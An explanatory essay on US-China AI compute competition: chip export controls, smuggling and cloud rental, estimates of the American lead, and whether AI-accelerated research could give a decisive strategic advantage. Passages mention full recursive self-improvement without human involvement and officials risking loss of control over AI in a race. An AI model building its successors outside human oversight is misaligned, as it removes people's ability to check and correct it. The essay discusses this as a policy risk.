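# Does the American lead in computing power tempt the United States to sprint to superintelligence?

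## What do "compute lead" and "sprint to superintelligence" mean?

The United States and its allies control far more of the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI) than China does. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025 and China had about 15 percent. That margin contributes to a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The debate is over whether a country with most of the chips should hurry to build such a system before anyone else can or use its margin to proceed carefully. Officials, company heads and commentators often mean different things by the same words, especially "lead" and "race".

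### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets those weights. A program gives the model text, images or practice problems, measures the error in each response and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, called inference, requires new calculations for every piece of every answer. Training and inference both consist largely of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar AI chips do thousands of them at once, which ordinary processors cannot. The computing power these chips supply is usually called "compute".

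Compute for training mostly affects how good a model is. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are observed patterns in which performance improves predictably as compute, data and model size increase. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Data and algorithms matter too, but chips are physical goods that a government can stop at a border, unlike algorithms.

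Compute for running models determines how many customers a company can serve, how many copies of a model can work at the same time, and how long each copy can spend on a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. So a country short of chips might train an excellent model and still be unable to run a million copies of it.

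A compute lead is how many times more AI compute one country has than another. On Segal's figures, the American lead over China was about five to one. A capability lead is how many months one country's best models are ahead of the other's. The large American advantage in chips has not produced an equally large advantage in models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, says that Chinese laboratories have built models close to American ones because of their talent, their use of loopholes in US rules, and large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter rules, so its account of the causes is not neutral.

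### How export controls restrict chips

The chip supply chain has a few chokepoints. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Governments can therefore monitor and limit the flow of chips and chipmaking tools more easily than the flow of ideas.

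US export controls work mainly through licences. A company needs one from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell advanced AI chips or certain chipmaking tools to China and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes how the controls have widened "in fits and starts" since October 2022. The newest rule, from November 2026, covers remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of buying the chips. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China.

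A licence requirement still allows sales that the government approves. In January 2026, BIS began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, under conditions, according to its *News and Updates*.

In its statement on remote access, BIS (2026) refers to ordinary AI chips, the kind that data centres already use, as "super intelligence (SI) chips" and calls the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology". This wording does not mean that anyone has built superintelligence, or that the chips serve a project to build it.

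### Four terms that carry the argument

**Superintelligence.** A superintelligent system would outdo the leading specialists in chip design, virology, military planning and persuasion all at once, unlike a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. No such system exists. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect the scaling laws to hold, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Other researchers, Segal adds, are more sceptical.

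**Recursive self-improvement** is the use of AI to build better AI, which may speed up progress. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which each version of Claude could build the next with no human involvement. That would be "full" recursive self-improvement. The partial kind, in which AI does a growing share of the work under human direction, is already under way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees the company's research from the inside, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

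Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the full version with a hypothetical company that makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. On paper, the copies equal a million researchers working around the clock. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. Both the copies and their experiments need chips, so the country with the most compute could have the largest such workforce.

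A **decisive strategic advantage** is a superiority so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. A cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid would not be enough, because a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues call that kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance" and reserve "strategic monopoly" for the kind that also removes the nuclear threat. A state would have a strategic monopoly if, for instance, it could find every hostile missile submarine and mobile launcher and shoot down any missiles that escaped. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the same nuclear test and adds that the advantage must come suddenly. If superintelligence improved a country's forces only gradually, rivals could run their own projects and keep up.

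That condition is why recursive self-improvement matters so much to people who expect a decisive advantage. Their argument has three steps, and a person can accept any one of them and doubt the next. They argue that chips allow automated research, that automated research brings on superintelligence suddenly, and that the suddenness leaves rivals no time to respond.

**Breakout time** is the time a state would need to reach superintelligence once it decided to try. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and react. *AI Breakout Time* uses a lower threshold, either full recursive self-improvement or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack, and proposes an international pause that would keep everyone at least two to three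 years away from it.

Breakout time depends on both chips and models. The essay suggests, as a rough illustration, that a weaker starting model with twice as many chips might give about the same breakout time as a stronger model with half as many. Unlike enriched uranium, which does nothing to speed up the enrichment of the rest, a good AI model helps its owner build the next one, so the last stretch should go faster than the one before. A country with a large compute lead and the best models therefore has the shortest breakout time, whether or not it intends to break out.

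### Holding a lead, keeping it, and sprinting

A compute lead is a country's position at a given date. The American lead grew largely out of business decisions. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Most of the compute in the American lead therefore belongs to companies that compete with one another, and no government office can direct all of it toward one goal without first taking unusual steps.

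People support the policy of keeping a lead for very different reasons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that Washington close gaps in the chip controls, protect model weights from theft and make sure that data centres have enough electricity. Its stated purpose was to gain time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. Governments can also give up some of a lead on purpose. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China, its under-secretary argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Whether or not it was wise, that decision suggests that not every American choice about chips serves a sprint to superintelligence.

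Sprinting is one possible use of a lead. It means deliberately pushing to reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive strategic advantage, putting speed before caution. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the dominant view in US politics was that the country should preserve a general technological advantage over China, but they argued that this need not include a race to superintelligence.

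Even careful work can blur the distinction between superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most tasks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman quote the recommendation's wording, which concerns AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues discuss it as a plan to build superintelligence and gain a strategic monopoly. The difference matters because a country might profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, without needing to be first.

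A country can also keep a lead while going slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports maintaining export controls and also asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is unclear whether both aims can be pursued together for long, but they do not contradict each other. They can seem to when "race" is used to mean both keeping a lead and sprinting.

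### How to recognise a sprint

Intentions are hard to see, but one outward sign of a sprint is the concentration of compute in a single urgent project. At present rival companies hold the chips, and each divides its share among training, experiments and paying customers. In the version of a Manhattan Project that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defence, to channel chips into a guarded compound in the desert. Satellites would spot such a place easily. A big cluster is weak evidence by itself, because companies build big clusters for commercial reasons. A bulk shift of chips from paying customers to a crash research programme would be stronger evidence.

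Another sign of a sprint is skipping safety checks to save time. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Outsiders can seldom see which tests a laboratory has skipped, though Amodei's proposal to embed outside experts with employee-like access as evaluators would make this easier. Companies may also rush testing just to beat one another to market, so hurried testing does not prove that anyone is seeking world dominance.

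The remaining mark of a sprint is that the government states dominance over rivals as its aim. This mark is the easiest to observe but also the easiest to fake, since a government can boast about a project it does not have or keep quiet about one it does. A declared plan to reach superintelligence first and then dictate terms would count, but talk of "leadership" or "winning" is too vague, as is the official habit of calling all AI "super intelligence".

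A sprint in the full sense shows all of these signs together. Researchers disagree about how obvious these signs would be. Katzke and Futerman believe a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that governments don't have to rely on spies to tell them apart.

### The dispute

People who agree on all these definitions still draw opposite conclusions from the lead. Some say that the United States should use it before it fades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose case Katzke and Futerman summarise, expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over those without it. On that view, waiting gives Beijing time to catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan would help China. Others answer that the lead gives the United States time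 to be careful. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make their systems behave as intended. He also believes that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state which openly used its lead to seek dominance would invite sabotage or attack, because its rivals would consider it too dangerous to let it finish. All of them assume that the lead is big enough and will last long enough to matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities such a lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last.

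## How large is the American compute lead, and how long can it last?

Estimates of the American compute lead range from about threefold to more than tenfold, and comparisons of yearly chip production show gaps of twentyfold to more than a hundredfold. Much of the spread comes from analysts counting different things.

### What the estimates count

The lowest figure comes from a plain count of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and China would have 4.6 million. This count treats weak and strong chips alike. About 2.7 million of China's chips were versions that Nvidia had modified to comply with US rules, and the other 1.9 million came from Huawei, so the gap in computing power was wider than three to one.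 But CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would narrow the gap.

Many analysts account for differences in chip quality by counting in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence that the true number lies between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. That is 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million, close to the 15 percent share that Segal gave for May 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also puts China's share at about 15 percent and predicts that it will hold through 2027.

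The estimated lead also depends on which compute counts as Chinese. A count of chips on Chinese soil misses the Nvidia chips that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rents in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk counts all the compute that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent.

Two estimates from late 2026 are higher than Segal's five to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November, at roughly seven to one. The difference between these two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's range, whose top is more than twice its bottom.

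Yearly production gives far larger ratios. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's on assumptions that favour Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei would still produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei's chips kept the same average performance while their number rose fivefold, Nvidia's output would have to grow about twelvefold in two years for Huawei's share to fall that far, so the 2 percent figure depends heavily on Nvidia's plans working out. Nvidia also sells to the whole world, so not all of its output adds to the American lead, but the comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make.

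The Institute for Progress avoids that last problem by comparing Huawei with American production as a whole. It estimates American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. David Feith cites this estimate in a text for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

If American production adds forty times as much compute each year as Chinese production, the American lead in installed compute will move toward forty to one as old chips are retired. China can narrow that lead by importing, smuggling or renting compute, and it has done all three.

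This is also why the eleven-fold lead cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) should be read with caution. It is a study's forecast of the lead the United States would have if it tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute, a policy Anthropic was arguing for.

### How the controls developed

The October 2022 export rules covered both advanced chips and the tools for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. China acquired about 790,000 of them, by CSIS's count, before Washington extended the rules to cover them in October 2023.

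Nvidia then designed the H20, with less processing power but fast memory. That made it poor for training, but City Journal called it "formidable" for running finished models. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in the spring of 2025 and approved them again in August. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticised the block as a tactic without a strategy.

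Controls on chipmaking tools have been steadier. Since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced machines out of China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. A ban on tools takes effect more slowly than a ban on chips, because it limits what China can make in five years' time rather than what it can buy this year.

The decision in January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China case by case was a bigger concession than allowing H20 sales had been, because the H200 is a full-strength chip from Nvidia's previous generation. The Institute for Progress estimates that clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are only 1.5 times as good for training. A Chinese laboratory with enough H200s could therefore match an American training supercomputer by spending about 50 percent more. Blackwell chips are up to five times as good for some kinds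 of inference, but the two are nearly equal for many others. In November 2026, Reuters cited a House committee as saying that the US government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months. Fewer may have been delivered, since Beijing has been discouraging its companies from relying on American chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be nearly a quarter of the total computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China had. Court cases also point to large-scale smuggling. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

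Trade statistics offer another way to look for smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note that China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it ships exports. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's as an export to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Some of these servers are ordinary and legal. But those that pass through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues see only AI servers selling at that price. They estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The customs records don't identify the chips inside, but it is reasonable to infer from the price that these are AI servers.

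Smuggled chips are easy to find in China but very expensive. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. The markup suggests that the controls still make the best chips scarce, though critics of the controls can point to the open sale. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 percent more for compute overall than they would without sanctions.

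Renting was cheaper and, until November 2026, legal. US export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could train a model on banned chips as long as the chips stayed outside China. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, estimates between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely. ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about 1 million.

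In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a report in the Russian trade press, cited a South China Morning Post forecast that China's remote access would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. At that level, rented chips alone would equal ChinaTalk's estimate of China's whole supply.

US policymakers disagreed over whether to close the gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine "exports" to include remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) set out the case for leaving rental alone: it lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps customers for American cloud providers, and gives the government access it can cut off later. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*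 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August BIS began to map how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

A scandal then sped things up. US agencies were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on suspicion of supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. In November 2026, leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive and suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the China research firm Rhodium Group, summarises reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Jensen Huang resigned at the board's request and returned 11 days later, after the board had heard from senior US government figures. ChinaTechNews'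 *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that he denied to Congress believing that Alice Huang was a spy and said that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, which restricts sales to foreign organisations that the department considers a security risk.

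The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It gets around the old limit of export law by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of compute, wherever those data centres are. If a data centre takes on such customers after it already has the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future supplies.

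The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule narrows the ways foreign factories can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. It also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

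Two features of the rule leave room for Chinese customers. BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule could end most rental or merely put it under supervision, depending on who is deciding. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or a social media user sees next. To police that exemption, an inspector would have to know what the chips in a data centre are running. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

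Early signs suggest the rule has had an effect. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reports that Asian data centres are trying to sell capacity to American customers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have paused loans for related projects. These reports cover only the rule's first two weeks, before BIS had shown how freely it would grant licences.

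### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

The capability lead is much smaller than one might expect from the compute lead. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Raschka compared it with models that the public can use, so the calculation leaves out anything stronger that American companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months overall.

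One reason for the mismatch is that a country's total compute is a poor guide to how good any one of its models will be. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them cheaply. China needs only one or two laboratories with enough chips for a large training run. CSIS judged that it could already assemble clusters as big as the largest American one at the time, which had about 100,000 GPUs.

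American compute is spread over several competitors. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, far less than the nine-to-one national ratio. Even that overstates the likely difference in model quality, because under the scaling laws each further gain takes a multiple of the compute used before.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, narrows the gap further. It gives a developer worked examples without the search for approaches that work, which takes up much of the compute used to train a model from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers on an industrial scale, and OpenAI and Google have condemned the practice too. All three have a commercial interest in the matter, since they lose business to cheap imitators. But Anthropic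 also cites a former ByteDance researcher, who described distillation as a shortcut that spares Chinese laboratories the work of building their own data, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door". Distillation helps a follower more than a leader because it requires a better model to copy. It also takes compute, and Anthropic expects that tighter chip controls would make it harder.

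So Chinese models stayed close to American ones partly by relying on American chips and models. In November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories moved against chip smuggling, chip rental and model distillation at once, according to *AI*, a newsletter commentary by Parekh (2026) that describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. If these three channels stay closed and Chinese models still keep within three months of American ones, compute matters less to the capability lead than supporters of the controls believe.

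CSIS expects that by 2030 training a single leading model could take millions of GPUs. A country that can gather 100,000 chips from legal purchases, smugglers and its own factories may not be able to gather several million. In that case, the compute lead would start to widen the gap between American and rival models, which is now a few months.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

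Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter export controls argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner and waste the chance to keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their orders pay for Huawei's next chip.

There is some evidence for this. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese firms have begun to run strong models on chips from Huawei and its competitor Cambricon, and to train some on domestic chips. It also says the shortage has encouraged Chinese developers to build models that need less compute. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that reached a similar conclusion about the wider supply chain.

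But Hugging Face finds only a correlation, and China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls existed. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years earlier. If the controls caused the drive for self-reliance, relaxing them should weaken it, and the H200 decision was a partial test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that H200 sales help Chinese laboratories in the short term but do not appear to change China's push to make its own chips. The Institute for Progress expected that exported chips would add to China's supply and do little to slow domestic production. The evidence so far favors the view that selling chips to China does little to weaken its drive for self-reliance, though a few months of sales cannot show what a decade of sales would do.

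Chinese factories also face physical limits. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. In 2022 its leading chipmaker, SMIC, used older machines to make a fairly advanced generation of chips by exposing each pattern several times. CSIS likens this slow method to overlaying several rough stencils to make one fine picture. China also struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million GPUs to China.

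CSIS nevertheless warns against assuming that China must follow the path Western chipmakers took. Chinese carmakers came to lead in electric vehicles without mastering the petrol engine. Huawei is reportedly testing an extreme ultraviolet prototype and hopes for volume production in 2027. Chinese researchers could also find ways to train models with far less compute. Anthropic argues in response that finding them requires experiments, which use compute, so the country with more chips should make more such discoveries.

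Both sides can be partly right. Huawei could grow very fast because of the controls and still fall further behind Nvidia, as the Council on Foreign Relations projects. The American lead depends on whether Chinese production grows faster than American supply.

### How long the lead could last

The American lead depends more on spending than on export controls. Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, according to public reports that the AI Futures Project cites. If they also paid 60 percent more for the same compute, they would have got between a sixth and a seventh as much, which is close to the lead that several analysts report. In this rough estimate, the spending gap accounts for a factor of four and the higher price for a factor of 1.6. Export controls can also reduce Chinese spending, because companies cannot buy chips that nobody will sell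 them. Still, the estimate suggests that much of the lead would survive looser controls and that a collapse in American investment would shrink it substantially. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years.

Rhodium Group modelled how policy could change the lead by 2030. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent. In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute from the large American cloud providers. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, which widens the gap from six-fold to twelve-fold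 in 2027. Each scenario has variants for how well China expands its own chip production.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production disappoints | Gap in 2030 if it expands well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

If policy has no effect on Chinese chip production, strict enforcement gives the larger lead in either case. If Jensen Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese production take off and a transactional policy holds it back, the comparison is between the bottom right of the table and the top middle, and the lead by 2030 is five-fold in both. Strict enforcement still gives a larger lead before then.

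The ratio leaves out two advantages of the transactional policy. Under it, American cloud providers would host much of China's compute, and Washington could cut off that access in a crisis, whereas it could not cut off chips made in Chinese factories. If Chinese factories greatly increased their output instead, China would probably keep closing the gap after 2030.

In three of the four cases the lead is smaller in 2030 than in 2027, which gives some support to the view that the United States has limited time to use its advantage. In the fourth, where enforcement is strict and Chinese production disappoints, the lead is still growing in 2030 and the United States has less reason to hurry. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. Meanwhile,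 China would keep building its own chip industry.

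## Can a compute lead be turned into lasting power over rivals?

For an American lead in chips to give the United States power over China, the chips have to produce better models, the models have to speed up AI research, the faster research has to widen the American lead, and the wider lead has to bring military or economic dominance. The evidence that models speed up AI research became much stronger in 2026, but the argument that a wider lead would bring dominance still rests mostly on guesses about systems that nobody has built.

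### From more chips to better models

Extra chips let a company train a larger model and test more ideas. Scaling laws make the gain from a larger training run fairly predictable, which is the best reason to expect more chips to produce better models.

The main objection is that better algorithms have recently contributed more than extra chips to the growth in what models can do, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations and that outsiders have usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which new algorithms work.

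Researchers combine chips and algorithms into one measure, effective compute, which is the amount of hardware compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that learns to train the same model with a sixth of the chips has, in effect, six times as many chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year.

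Other methods give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, pairing each year's published model design with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs 3.7 times, a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than a doubling each year. But their figure leaves out much of what the leading companies do, because they used only public methods and tiny training runs and looked only at pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

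If most of the gain comes from data rather than design, a follower can copy a good part of it through distillation. But some algorithms help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A country with few chips would benefit less from such a design even if it learned of it on the same day as the leader.

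### What a lead is worth in months

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, turns a compute lead into time. Suppose a leader has R times as much hardware as a follower, both use the same algorithms, and effective compute grows G-fold a year in both countries. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has multiplied its own effective compute by R. That takes T years, where G^T = R, so:

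T = ln R / ln G

If algorithms improve sixfold a year and hardware grows fourfold, G is 24. The sixfold figure is an estimate by Ho and colleagues. The fourfold figure is an assumption, and it may be too high if outsiders have overestimated the size of recent training runs. At G = 100, progress is about 45 percent faster.

| Compute lead | Worth at G = 24 | Worth at G = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (Rhodium's 2027 gap under strict enforcement) | 9.4 months | 6.5 months |
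| 5-fold (Segal's figures for May 2025) | 6.1 months | 4.2 months |
| 3.5-fold (Parrack's ratio between leading laboratories) | 4.7 months | 3.3 months |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because companies rather than countries train models. It also fits fairly well with the actual capability lead, which analysts put at three to nine months.

When both countries' progress speeds up equally, the leader is fewer months ahead, but on any given day its best model still has R times the effective compute of its rival's. To widen that gap, the leader has to speed up more than its rival does.

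The estimate of a nine-month lead depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms spread freely. Suppose instead that the leader keeps its methods secret and the follower has to use algorithms that are a year old. At sixfold yearly progress, the follower falls behind by another factor of six. A 12-fold lead in hardware becomes a 72-fold lead in effective compute, worth about 16 months instead of nine. Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting off China's access to American chips and models. On these numbers, a lead that long would also require a good deal of secrecy.

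The result also changes if compute compounds, so that the country with more chips also improves its algorithms faster. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows 48-fold a year and the follower's grows 24-fold. A 12-fold lead becomes 24-fold after one year and 48-fold after two. The follower would then need nearly 15 months to reach the level the leader had at that point, and the delay would still be growing.

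### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether a compute lead compounds depends a lot on how much research AI can do, because AI systems that do research run on chips. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

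Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check that judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

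In the illustration above, doubling the pace of progress squares G, so a G of 24 would become 576. If both countries sped up equally, a 12-fold lead would then be worth less than five months. If the pace rose only 1.4 times, METR's lower estimate, G would go from 24 to about 86, close to the right-hand column of the table.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Since the supply of chips isn't growing faster, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. New algorithms come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy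 ones are used up, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist disputes the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. That jump came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 looks similar and could be the same one-time gain arriving later. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. METR accepts that other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about what has kept the pace high since then, and the evidence on that is largely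 redacted.

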